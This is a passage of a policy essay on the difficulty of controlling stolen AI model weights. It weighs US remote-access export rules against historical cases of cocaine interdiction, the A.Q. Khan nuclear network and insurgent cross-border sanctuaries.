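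A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each rental would be below the threshold, and if each operator had many other customers, the 50 percent test would not apply either. The company could hardly train one large model on these 7,000 accelerators, since training needs fast links between the chips, but it could run more than 200 copies of K3, because separate copies don't need to be linked. Once BIS noticed the pattern, it could send letters telling particular operators that they need a licence.

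None of these limits depends on which model a customer runs. In the earlier example of the engineer who took weights to Shanghai, the small hosting firm in Malaysia could keep a copy running on 32 H200s for a customer from Turkey or Brazil, and the remote-access rule would not cover this. The rule may still help investigators, because data centres that want American chips now have a reason to record who owns their customers. Those records could show who rented the machines on which stolen weights were found.

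The rule also has little practical effect on a copy that runs on Huawei's accelerators in China, where BIS cannot inspect data centres.

### Does BIS have the power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export and re-export of items and their transfer within a foreign country, but it does not mention renting out computing power. BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill covering remote access, and WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule without such a law.

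BIS's best argument is that the rule still controls chips. The government has long been able to require a licence for an ordinary machine if the buyer will use it to build missiles. In the same way, it can refuse to let a chip go to a data centre that will serve a Chinese developer. A change in an item's use within a country already counts as a transfer, so a data centre that buys chips for one purpose and later uses them for another has arguably made a transfer.

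This argument is strong for new shipments and fairly good for changes of use. It is weakest for a data centre that has served the same Chinese tenant on the same chips since 2024, because there has been no new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires such operators to get a licence within 90 days but does not specify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

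The claim about the 2023 rule is harder to accept. BIS says that the words "for an entity" always covered a data centre's main remote user, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and operators signed leases on that understanding. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable. BIS's reading is possible, since a landlord can buy furniture for a tenant who will never own it. Punishing a company for not guessing that reading would be much harder to defend.

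As of early December 2026, no company appears to have challenged the rule in court. The Act lets BIS issue export controls without the usual public comment beforehand, and it rules out most of the grounds on which companies usually sue federal agencies. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its authority under the Act or had violated the Constitution. Many of the companies with the most to lose are foreign operators that need BIS's approval for their next order of chips, so they may prefer to apply for a licence than to sue.

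That dependence gives the rule most of its force abroad. BIS cannot send officers into a data centre in Johor to switch off a Chinese tenant, but an operator that expects to replace its H100s with newer chips in two or three years has a strong reason to obey. That reason is much weaker for an operator that plans to run its current machines until they wear out, and K3 already runs on those machines.

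## What does the history of smuggling show?

Governments were trying to stop smuggled goods at borders long before they tried to stop AI accelerators. Cocaine is easy to hide and cheap to replace, while uranium-enrichment centrifuges are bulky and few factories can make their parts. The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan is the closest precedent for stolen weights and the machines that run them, because it sold centrifuges together with their designs, some of which were computer files.

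### What a seizure costs the smuggler

When police seize a kilogram of cocaine, the smuggler loses only what it costs to buy and send another, which is less than the street value police usually announce. In 1986, a kilogram cost about $7,000 in the exporting country and about $35,000 wholesale in the United States, according to *Sealing the Borders*, a RAND study for the US Defense Department (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988). Dealers then divided it into grams and sold it for several times as much.

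Suppose a smuggler spends $17,000 to buy and send a kilogram of a drug: $7,000 for the drug, $1,000 for the pilot and $9,000 for everything else. Suppose also that the kilogram sells on the street for $300,000 when police seize 20 percent of shipments. The table shows what happens if police seize more and users pay the whole increase in the smuggler's costs.

| Share seized | Kilograms sent for each one that arrives | Smuggler's cost per kilogram delivered | Street price per kilogram |
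|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | $21,250 | $300,000 |
| 50 percent | 2 | $34,000 | $312,750 |
| 80 percent | 5 | $85,000 | $363,750 |
| 90 percent | 10 | $170,000 | $448,750 |

Raising the share seized from 20 to 50 percent adds only about 4 percent to the street price if pilots' pay and dealers' other costs stay the same. The increase would be larger in practice, because pilots want more money for more risk and more expensive stock raises dealers' costs. Reuter and colleagues assumed that pay for risk rises with the square of the risk, so the pilot in the example would want $6,250 instead of $1,000. They also assumed that each extra dollar at the border adds two dollars on the street. With both changes, the street price rises by 15.5 percent. That would put off some buyers, but the trade would still be very profitable.

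### The RAND model

The example leaves out a smuggler's ability to change routes. Reuter and colleagues built a computer model in which smugglers choose among eleven routes. The smugglers estimate each route's risk from recent seizures, usually take the routes that seem safest, and occasionally try the others. Sending a quantity *q* along one route costs *aq* + *bq*^*r*, where *a* and *b* depend on the route and the drug. Because *r* is greater than one, each kilogram costs more as a route gets busier. Reuter and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it favours the police. In reality, heavy traffic might overwhelm the police.

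In the base case, police intercepted 20 percent of shipments. When the researchers raised this to 50 percent on five routes, seizures rose by 58 percent and smugglers' costs by 38 percent, but the cost of getting cocaine to the user rose by only about 4 percent. With ten of the eleven routes at 50 percent, smugglers' costs rose by 70 percent and the cost of getting cocaine to the user by less than 10 percent. In the study's chart, the overall chance of losing a shipment never exceeds about 26 percent, because smugglers moved to the route that was still safe.

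A second set of runs let users buy less as the price rose. Cocaine consumption fell by 15 percent with five risky routes and by 25 percent with ten. Many of the model's inputs were educated guesses. The researchers also deliberately used high estimates of how strongly users respond to price, so the real effect could have been smaller.

Events in the 1980s fitted the model fairly well. Annual civilian spending on interdiction rose from $263 million in 1981 to $605 million in 1986, and cocaine seizures grew from less than 2 tonnes in 1981 to more than 25 in 1985. Yet the American wholesale price fell from about $60,000 a kilogram to $35,000. Reuter and colleagues suggest that smugglers took less care and sent bigger loads because the drug had become cheaper to replace. A large number of seizures, of cocaine or of AI accelerators, is therefore poor evidence that a control is working.

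Marijuana was easier to stop because it is bulky for its value. In the model, raising the risk on ten routes cut consumption of imported marijuana by 60 percent. But the model couldn't include American growers, who were already replacing some of the imports. Similarly, a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's accelerators could use Chinese ones instead.

The US Coast Guard's main difficulty was telling smugglers from everyone else at sea. Only 4 percent of the vessels it boarded were carrying drugs. When it had a tip about a vessel, the figure was higher but still just 12 percent or so.

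### Record seizures and record supply

Police now seize a much larger share of the world's cocaine, but the market has kept growing. In figures published by ReliefWeb, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated 2023 production at 3,708 tons and reported seizures of 2,275 tons, or 61 percent of production. The true share is lower, because UNODC estimates production as pure cocaine, while many seized packages contain other substances.

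Potential cocaine production and cocaine seizures both reached new records in 2024, according to UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*. Potential production had more than quadrupled in ten years, and seizures had grown at roughly the same rate. The correlation between the two from 2005 to 2024 was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation, as we would expect if police were catching a fairly steady share of a growing flow. UNODC estimates that the amount left for users after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

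UNODC was more optimistic about seizures in 2023. ThePrint quotes it as saying that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent. Supply might well have grown even more without them. But a market can still boom when more than half of the product is seized, if producers can make more of it cheaply.

Smugglers have also kept changing routes. In the 1980s, they responded to patrols between Colombia and Florida by sending cocaine through Mexico. More recently they turned to Europe, where seizures in western and central countries increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023. UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that in 2024 traffickers moved away from large shipments, often hidden among fruit, and shifted from big North Sea ports to small ports in southern Europe. European seizures fell that year. Seizures in Asia were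 more than six times as high in 2024 as in 2015.

Governments have had more effect on the supply of a drug where they control the land it grows on. UNODC's *List of findings* estimates that the world produced 2,100 tons of illegal opium in 2025, down more than 70 percent from 2022, mainly because the Taliban banned the crop in Afghanistan. No border force has achieved a comparable cut. Even so, the number of people using opiates stayed about the same over the previous five years, possibly because traders had large stocks.

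### From Almelo to Dubai

In 1972 Khan began working for an engineering firm in Amsterdam that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco's centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium needed for a chain reaction from the rest. With more processing, the same machines can make material for a bomb. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating German designs for a newer centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts.

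In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for writing letters that asked for secret information, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium with centrifuges based on the stolen designs. Building them had taken years of work and many purchases from Western suppliers.

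Khan later sold the technology abroad. His biggest known order came from Libya, after a meeting with Libyan officials in Istanbul in 1997. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* says Libya wanted a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, for which the network had to buy or make about a million parts. The network also supplied uranium gas for the centrifuges and a design for a nuclear weapon.

About half a dozen workshops in different countries made or assembled the main centrifuge components. The best known belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Malaysia, whose parent company served the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, supervised the work there. The network bought hundreds of tonnes of aluminium for centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and Switzerland, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery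 Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010).

The factory normally made parts for cars and the oil and gas industry, so precision metal tubes might not have looked strange there. Malaysian police stressed in a statement published by Iran Watch that the components could not form a complete centrifuge on their own. An export official checking one box would have had trouble recognising what the parts were for.

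The factory sent its parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003, according to a company statement cited in OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled much of the network's trade and money from Dubai. President George W. Bush later named one of Tahir's companies, SMB Computers, as a front for the network. Dubai was useful because huge numbers of containers pass through it on their way elsewhere, and a new invoice could hide the goods' origin.

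### The BBC China

The CIA had a source inside the network when the fourth consignment left Malaysia in August 2003. Satellites tracked the five containers to Dubai, where the network relabelled the parts "used machinery" and loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. The American government then asked Germany and the shipping company for help, and the company sent the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed the containers on October 4.

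The cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars, and American officials told reporters that losing it helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programme that December (HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003)). The seizure was probably one of several reasons, since Libya had already been discussing its weapons with Britain and the United States since March and wanted sanctions to end.

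Libya's decision damaged the network more than the loss of five containers did, because it let inspectors into the country and gave them evidence about Libya's suppliers. The seizure also led investigators to a workshop near Johannesburg, where they found a piping system built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Malaysia detained Tahir. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, received a pardon and spent several years under house arrest.

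By then the network had been operating for well over a decade. Libya had received the factory's first three consignments, and Business Recorder reports that another shipment reached Libya unnoticed in March 2004. Iran and North Korea had also received centrifuge technology. Iran's first centrifuge model was derived from Khan's designs, and Iran learned to make it in large numbers, so closing the network did not end Iranian enrichment.

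Few members of the network went to prison for long. Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the network had more than 50 important participants in several countries. One German supplier served two years, two of his associates in South Africa served mostly house arrest, and many others never faced charges. Each country could prosecute only the people it could catch, and some had not yet made the relevant exports a serious crime.

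### When states may board a ship

American officials presented the BBC China operation as an early success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which Bush had announced on May 31, 2003. Other officials later said the operation was part of older intelligence work on Khan. Governments in the initiative agree to help each other stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and related materials. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 105 participating countries and the Holy See.

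An incident in December 2002 had shown why the Bush administration wanted such an agreement. A Spanish warship stopped a freighter carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The crew could legally board the freighter because the North Korean registry listed no ship of that name. But Yemen could lawfully buy the missiles, so American and Spanish officials found no legal basis for taking them and let the ship go (Congressional Research Service).

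Participants in the initiative agree to make full use of the powers they already have over ships in their ports and ships flying their flag, but they gain no new right to seize such cargo. They can ask the captain of a suspect plane to land for inspection, or refuse the plane permission to cross their airspace. A search on the high seas still normally needs the flag state's consent. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, participants can also ask a country outside the initiative to approve a particular search.

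Some countries agree on boarding procedures in advance so that a search can begin quickly. The United States has signed boarding agreements with several countries that register many foreign-owned ships, including Panama and Liberia. Under some of these agreements, American officers may board a ship if the other government does not answer a request within a few hours. A 2005 treaty protocol makes it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by sea and sets rules for boarding, but it still requires the consent of the country where the ship is registered. According to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*, only 33 countries have acted on the protocol, and some popular ship registries remain outside the initiative.

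The BBC China was an easy case legally because its German owner cooperated and Italy searched it in port. A North Korean ship sailing directly to a friendly port would have been much harder to stop. The Proliferation Security Initiative does not cover model weights, and adding them would help only with copies on ships or planes that somebody already suspected. A company that controls a cable or a server can cooperate as the BBC China's owner did, but only if someone tells it which transfer to stop.

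### The files in Switzerland

Urs Tinner's father, Friedrich, had done business with Khan since the 1970s, and Urs's brother, Marco, managed the family company's accounts. In 2003 the CIA recruited the family, which became a valuable source on the network and received at least $1 million. Swiss investigators, who began an inquiry in 2004, seized the family's computers and found encrypted designs for nuclear warheads.

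*Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) says that the warheads in the files found in Switzerland were smaller and more advanced than the one in the plans found in Libya. The Libyan plans showed a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The files in Switzerland apparently came from Pakistan's programme and would have suited a country that wanted to fit a warhead on a missile. In an interview described in Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*, Khan denied supplying them.

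Inspectors could seal the Libyan documents and move them to Washington, but not digital files that might exist elsewhere. A senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, doubted that the Tinners had the only copies. The family refused to tell Swiss investigators where any others were.

In late 2007 the Swiss government secretly destroyed its evidence against the Tinners, erasing or shredding about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The files totaled roughly 500 gigabytes, or a third of the size of Kimi K3's weights. Justice Minister Christoph Blocher had refused an American request to hand the files over. The government said the designs endangered national security. Albright and Rietz believe it also hoped that the case, which embarrassed the CIA, would collapse without evidence.

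Copies soon turned up in Swiss archives. The order had been so secret that officials could not search all government departments for the files. The Swiss had also shared evidence with other governments and the atomic agency, and they had no duty to destroy it. Prosecutors recovered enough to rebuild their case, and in 2012 the three Tinners pleaded guilty to helping Libya's nuclear programme, but none had to spend more time in prison.

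If a government can't find every copy in its own offices, it has little chance of proving that a suspect has none. Albright and Rietz wrote after the trial that the Tinners might still have secret centrifuge and weapon designs. International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up* quotes an investigator who thought the files had spread too far to stop. That is an opinion, not evidence of a sale. No public evidence shows that anyone has built a bomb from these files, but nobody has publicly accounted for all the copies.

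### Why one copy of the weights is enough

A cocaine market needs new deliveries every week, and an insurgent army needs a steady supply of ammunition. Libya needed a great many different parts, and losing one consignment could delay the whole plant. But a thief needs to deliver a model's weights only once. The table compares the three kinds of physical goods with the warhead files.

| Goods | Deliveries needed | Replacing a lost delivery | What else the recipient needs |
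|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Continuous | Buy more from producers | Almost nothing |
| Centrifuge parts | Many, of different kinds | Months of specialised work | A complete plant and uranium |
| Warhead designs | One | Make another copy | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and skilled engineers |
| Weights of a large model | One | Copy the file again | Accelerators and electricity |

Suppose the authorities stop 90 percent of smuggling attempts. In the cocaine example, this would raise the street price by about half. If ten thieves each try once to steal the same weights, and their chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. To keep that chance below 10 percent, the authorities would have to stop about 99 percent of attempts.

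This calculation slightly understates the defenders' chances. A developer that discovers one attempt can close the gap that allowed it and search for others. A thief who works at the laboratory may not get a second chance, because catching him ends his access. Like Afghanistan's opium ban, security at the source acts before the goods have spread along many routes.

Seizing a later copy achieves much less, because a smuggler who loses one drive of weights still has the whole model if he kept a copy on another. Seizing a kilogram of cocaine, by contrast, reduces his supply by a kilogram. Copying the weights also leaves the developer's original intact.

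Once information has leaked, governments' best remaining option is to control the equipment needed to use it. Libya had a warhead design but no way to make the uranium for it, and its lack of equipment mattered more than any gaps in its information. Equipment controls are weaker for model weights because accelerators are ordinary commercial products, and a company may already have the few dozen it needs to run a model because it uses them for lawful work.

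Commercial motives may slow the spread of a stolen model a little. Khan could sell the same design to several governments because each also needed centrifuges from him. Someone who sells only a file risks having the first buyer resell it more cheaply, so seller and buyer both have a reason to keep it scarce. A foreign intelligence service would have its own reasons to keep the weights secret. While only a few people have the weights, police or spies might still find every copy, but they lose that chance if any holder publishes the file.

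## What does the history of insurgent sanctuaries show?

A rebel group can use a border as protection by attacking in one country and retreating to another, where the army chasing it normally has no right to follow. The territory that protects it is called a sanctuary. A stolen model on a foreign server has similar protection, so governments' experience with rebel sanctuaries may help predict what they could do about the model.

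### Why a border protects the weaker side

Governments usually have far more soldiers and weapons than the rebels they fight. *Rebels without borders* (Salehyan, 2006) argues that many rebels survive this disadvantage because a government's power to use force largely ends at its border, while rebels can recruit, train and rest on the other side. In December 1989, Charles Taylor invaded Liberia from Côte d'Ivoire with a few dozen men carrying rifles and pistols. The government had thousands of troops, but Taylor's men could retreat across the border until enough Liberians had joined them. Rebels captured and killed the president, Samuel Doe, the following September.

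An army that reaches the border can stop, which gives the rebels time to recover, or it can cross and fight on foreign soil. Crossing usually brings protests from other governments and may start a larger war. When Rwanda's defeated government fled to what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1994, the fighting spread there and grew into a regional war, as Salehyan describes in a later book. Soldiers can walk across most borders, but their governments are often unwilling to risk the consequences.

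A foreign base also makes it harder to negotiate peace. Salehyan points out in *Transnational Rebels* that a government cannot easily monitor rebels abroad. It may therefore misjudge their strength, and it has trouble checking whether they have disarmed as promised.

Some hosts shelter rebels by choice. Sudan, for example, helped the Lord's Resistance Army fight the government of neighbouring Uganda. In *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, Salehyan compares this to delegating a task. The host can hurt a rival without fighting it directly, but it gives up some control over its foreign policy because the rebels have their own aims.

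Other hosts are too weak to expel the rebels. Jordan's army drove out Palestinian armed groups in 1970 and 1971, and many of the fighters moved to Lebanon, whose government could not control them. Threats may persuade a government that is able to expel rebels, but help is more useful when the government is too weak to do so.

### How often sanctuary goes with victory

*How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 RAND study by Connable and Libicki, compared 89 insurgencies, from the Chinese civil war to the war in Iraq. RAND analysts answered questions about each one, including whether the rebels could retreat to an adjoining country. A second survey covered whether that country sheltered them willingly, and counted a host that merely tolerated the rebels as willing. The table covers the 73 wars that had ended and adds the percentage that the rebels won.

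| Sanctuary | Government won | Mixed outcome | Rebels won | Share won by rebels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 5 | 3 | 14 percent |
| In a country unable to expel them | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30 percent |
| In a willing country | 12 | 10 | 20 | 48 percent |

Rebels with a willing host won more than three times as often as rebels with no sanctuary. Rebels with an unwilling host won slightly less often than the average of 36 percent for all 73 wars, but there were only ten such wars, too few for a firm conclusion. Many of these groups had little or no outside support, so they may have been safe from attack but short of supplies. Connable and Libicki suggest that a sanctuary may be mainly a sign that a state is helping the rebels in other ways.

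They also ran a statistical test that compared 11 variables at once. Support from a foreign state was clearly associated with rebel success, while sanctuary just missed the usual standard for a reliable result. Many of the variables overlapped, so the test could not separate their effects well.

Salehyan studied how long civil conflicts lasted, using data from 1952 to 1999. He found that 55 percent of rebel groups had used territory outside the country they were fighting in. With other conditions set at typical values, a war had a 77 percent chance of continuing for another year if the rebels had no foreign presence. The chance rose to 89 percent if they made limited or occasional use of foreign territory, and to 95 percent if their use was extensive and lasting. If these chances stayed the same every year, the wars would last about 4, 9 and 20 more years on average (calculated from his figures).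 In his data, however, a war became more likely to continue the longer it had already lasted.

Weak neighbours seem to affect whether a war starts more than how long it lasts. In Salehyan's model, a civil war next door doubled a country's yearly risk of a new conflict, from 1.5 to 3 percent, but had no clear effect on the conflict's length. This fits RAND's finding that an unwilling host does little to help rebels win.

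The third comparative study, RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013), by Christopher Paul and colleagues, covered 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*, Paul lists three conditions that were present in every government victory but never all present in a defeat:

- the government's forces adapted to the enemy;
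- the government and its forces were clearly committed to the fight;
- they reduced the rebels' tangible support, meaning their ability to replace money, fighters and equipment.

An earlier RAND study of 30 of these wars, *Victory has a thousand fathers*, found that cutting off the rebels' tangible support was the best single predictor of government success. Tangible support is broader than sanctuary, because rebels can also get money, fighters and weapons at home.

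### Why the numbers may mislead

A willing host may choose rebels who already look likely to win. In that case, the rebels' strength would explain both the sanctuary and the victory. A long war also gives rebels more time to find a foreign base, so some bases may result from the war's length rather than cause it.

The end of colonial rule also complicates the evidence. In RAND's data, rebels fighting for independence or majority rule won eight of their nine completed wars. Many of them had bases in newly independent neighbouring countries, but European governments were giving up their colonies in many places anyway.

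The coding also depended on the judgement of analysts who usually knew who had won. The third condition in *Paths to Victory* is especially hard to separate from the result, because a winning government almost always makes it harder for rebels to replace their losses.

Connable and Libicki also applied their statistical model to 16 wars that were still going on, and it predicted 14 government victories and two mixed outcomes. One of the 16 was the war in Afghanistan, which the Taliban won in 2021. This single failure is a good reason not to treat a pattern in past wars as a forecast, though it does not disprove the model.

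The Greek civil war gives better evidence of cause and effect because a host changed its policy during the war. Communist rebels had used Yugoslavia as a base and a source of weapons since the mid-1940s. When the Greek army drove them out of their mountain positions in 1948, they recovered across the border and came back. In July 1949 the Yugoslav leader, Tito, who had broken with the Soviet Union, closed the border, and the rebels lost the war within months.

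Even in Greece, the loss of sanctuary only partly explains the rebels' defeat. The Greek army had improved and was about ten times the size of the rebel force, and the rebels had made themselves easier to defeat by trying to hold ground. Connable and Libicki consider the loss of Yugoslavia as a sanctuary essential to the rebels' collapse, but they warn governments against putting all their effort into closing sanctuaries.

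### The Morice Line

Tunisia became independent from France in March 1956 and let the FLN, the movement fighting for Algerian independence, train and arm fighters on its territory. France responded in 1957 by building the Morice Line, which ran for several hundred kilometres along the Algerian side of the border. The line combined minefields with an electric fence carrying about 5,000 volts. Sensors showed where someone had cut the fence, so that artillery could fire on the gap and troops could hunt down anyone who got through.

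FLN units repeatedly tried to cross in the winter and spring of 1958. By French counts, they lost more than 6,000 fighters in about seven months, and large crossings mostly stopped. Rebel groups inside Algeria ran short of weapons, and French offensives in 1959 and 1960 weakened them further.

The line cut infiltration, but it took tens of thousands of soldiers to guard and did nothing to make French rule more acceptable to Algerians. Voters in France were also tiring of the war. In September 1959 President Charles de Gaulle offered Algerians a vote on their future, and in July 1962 Algeria became independent. RAND counts Algeria among the wars that governments lost despite defeating or suppressing the rebels.

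Thousands of FLN soldiers stayed in Tunisia and Morocco, where French troops could not attack them without starting a wider war. After independence, these soldiers marched into Algeria and helped decide who would govern it.

### Attacks on Tunisia and Cambodia

France also attacked across the border. On February 8, 1958, its aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef. The French said gunners there had fired on their planes. It was market day, and the bombs killed about 70 people, including schoolchildren.

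Tunisia confined the French troops still stationed there to their bases and complained to the UN Security Council. The United States and Britain mediated, which France had wanted to avoid because it regarded Algeria as an internal matter. The French government fell in April in a dispute over the mediators' proposals. A revolt in Algiers the next month led to de Gaulle's return to power, and the FLN kept its Tunisian bases.

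The American attack on Cambodia in 1970 achieved more militarily. North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces had kept supplies just inside Cambodia's eastern border for years. The country's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, had largely tolerated them until a coup removed him in March. On April 30 President Richard Nixon announced an attack by American and South Vietnamese troops. The Americans were to go no more than about 30 kilometres into Cambodia and leave by the end of June.

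The attackers captured about 23,000 individual weapons and 7,000 tons of rice. Losing these supplies probably delayed communist attacks and gave the United States more time to withdraw from Vietnam. But most of the communist troops had moved west, and the headquarters Nixon had named as a target escaped.

The attack set off protests across American universities, and National Guard soldiers killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio. By early 1971 Congress had forbidden the use of American ground troops in Cambodia. The attack did not end the sanctuary for long. North Vietnamese forces now held more of Cambodia than before and helped the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists, in a civil war. The Khmer Rouge took the capital in April 1975, two weeks before South Vietnam fell. Cambodia's coup and civil war had other causes too.

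### Pressure on Pakistan

After American and Afghan forces overthrew the Taliban in 2001, many of its members fled to Pakistan. They set up a headquarters in Quetta and moved fairly easily through the tribal areas on the border. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. Connable and Libicki class the sanctuary as willing, though with only local support. They cite reports that parts of the Pakistani government were still giving the Taliban money and supplies in 2009, while units of the army fought the insurgents.

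The United States tried both payments and threats. Between 2002 and 2017 it gave Pakistan more than $30 billion in aid and military reimbursements. American drones also carried out hundreds of strikes in the border areas, killing many commanders, but the Taliban quickly replaced them. Connable and Libicki considered remote strikes a questionable way to deny insurgents a sanctuary.

Pakistan could also put pressure on the United States, which needed Pakistani roads to supply its troops in Afghanistan. In November 2011 American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts. Pakistan closed the roads for seven months, and the United States had to use longer northern routes, which cost about $100 million a month more. The United States suspended most security aid to Pakistan in 2018, but by then it was preparing for direct talks with the Taliban. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

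Pakistan's military leaders saw the Taliban as a way to limit India's influence in Afghanistan. They expected their rivalry with India to continue long after the Americans left, and no American payment seems to have been large enough to change their minds. Closing the sanctuary might not have saved the Afghan government, which had many other weaknesses, but the attempt to make Pakistan close it clearly failed.

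Pakistan has since had a similar problem itself. The Pakistani Taliban, a separate group that fights the Pakistani government, uses Afghan territory as a refuge, and Pakistan has bombed targets there several times.

### Colombia's raid in Ecuador

On March 1, 2008, Colombian aircraft bombed a camp less than two kilometres inside Ecuador. It belonged to the FARC, a Marxist rebel group that had fought the Colombian government since the 1960s. The attack killed Raúl Reyes, one of the FARC's most senior leaders, and about two dozen other people, including four Mexican students and an Ecuadorian. Colombian troops then landed, took Reyes's body and several computers, and left within hours.

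Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations with Colombia, and both Ecuador and Venezuela sent troops to their Colombian borders. The Organization of American States declared that Colombia had violated Ecuador's sovereignty. Within a week, Colombia's president had apologised at a regional summit and the immediate danger of war had passed. Colombia and Ecuador did not fully restore relations until late 2010.

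Colombia lost much less in the raid than the United States lost by attacking Cambodia, because Colombia had a narrow target and did not try to hold territory. The raid also deprived the FARC of a leader who would be hard to replace and gave Colombia about 600 gigabytes of data. Interpol found no sign that Colombian officials had altered the files. But in 2011 Colombia's Supreme Court refused to accept them as evidence because the troops had collected them abroad without proper legal authority.

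By the time the FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016, it had also lost other leaders and thousands of fighters, so the raid was only one of many causes. Governments in RAND's data won 8 of the 11 finished wars in which they had captured or killed a dominant rebel commander. Those commanders mattered more to their groups than Reyes did to his, and a government that can capture or kill such a person may already be winning.

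Few disputes of this kind end as quickly as Colombia's did. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Salehyan found that most of the cross-border insurgencies he examined led to escalation between neighbouring states, though some led to successful cooperation on border security.

### Is a fence the best answer?

The political scientist Paul Staniland argued in a 2006 article, *Defeating Transnational Insurgencies*, that governments should concentrate on defending their own borders, which they can fence and guard without anyone else's consent. A state that willingly hosts insurgents will resist pressure, a weak host may be unable to respond to it, and an attack on either can widen the war.

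Algeria supports part of his argument, since the Morice Line did more military damage to the FLN than the bombing of Sakiet and caused much less trouble abroad. But a similar line would be far harder to guard on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, which is about 2,600 kilometres long and runs through high mountains. Pakistan had fenced most of it by 2022, yet attacks by the Pakistani Taliban increased.

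*The Fortification Dilemma* raises a different objection, which is that border fences may make rebels more popular. Rebels with foreign supplies can mount conventional attacks and can treat civilians badly. If a fence cuts off those supplies, they need more local support, so they harm fewer civilians and rely more on guerrilla attacks. A related paper, *Border Control and Insurgent Tactics*, concludes that border control works best together with efforts to win over the population.

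RAND's figures are inconclusive. Governments that built a national barrier won three wars and lost one, and three more were still going on. Staniland's advice seems sound for a government with a short border and enough soldiers, as long as it uses the time to address why people support the rebels.

### Does a model need a sanctuary?

A fence works against rebels because they have to keep crossing it to get food, ammunition and recruits, and to return to the country where they are fighting. Model weights need none of this, though the people who run the model have continuing needs that are smaller than an army's. The table compares rebels, model weights and the people who run the model.

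| | Rebel group | Stored weights | People running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplies | Food, weapons, medicine | None | Electricity, spare parts |
| People | Fighters and new recruits | None | A few engineers |
| Way back to the home country | Fighters cross the border | Not needed | An internet connection, if they have customers or targets there |
| If the host turns against them | Find another base and move everyone | Send a copy elsewhere | Send a copy and find other machines |

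A stored copy of a model is much harder to control than a rebel base. A border barrier would come too late, because the file has already crossed. The host government may be willing to help but unable to find the drive. Yugoslavia did lasting damage to the Greek rebels by closing its border, because they could not replace the support it had given them. If a host government seized a stolen model, the holder would lose nothing as long as another copy existed elsewhere.

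A raid has the same problem. Colombia could remove Reyes from the war by killing him, but destroying a server, by bomb or cyber operation, removes only the copy on it. Negotiation is not much easier, because inspectors can count the rifles that rebels hand over but could not be sure they had every copy of a file, as with the Tinners' warhead designs.

The comparison is closer for a large service that runs a stolen model, because a willing state with its own data centres can supply almost everything the service needs, much as a foreign sponsor does for rebels.

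The finding about tangible support is therefore relevant to a large service, though less so than to an army, because rebels lose fighters and use up ammunition every month, while accelerators can run for years without replacement.

The need for customers is a more immediate weakness. A company that sells access to a stolen model has to advertise, take payments and answer requests, and each of these can reveal who it is or where it operates. A foreign intelligence service that uses the model privately does not face this risk.

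Pressure on a host country could work better than it did in Pakistan if the host depends more on the home country than the reverse. Malaysia's data centres depend on the United States in this way, and the United States does not rely on Malaysia for anything comparable to the supply roads through Pakistan. China would probably be even harder to influence than Pakistan was, because it has its own accelerators.

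Sheltering weights is also safer than sheltering rebels. Armed groups can turn on their hosts or draw them into a war, while a file on a government server attracts little attention. Once the host has copied the file, it no longer needs the thief, and handing him over would not return the model.

Staniland's advice to defend one's own territory still has some use, but not at the border, because an attack that someone abroad carries out with a model arrives as ordinary internet traffic. Potential targets, such as American hospitals and power companies, can fix weaknesses in their own computers without asking any foreign government. This would help against every attacker, whatever model they use, but it would not prevent a host state from using stolen weights for surveillance or weapons research inside its own borders.

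## What can be done when the host country refuses to help?

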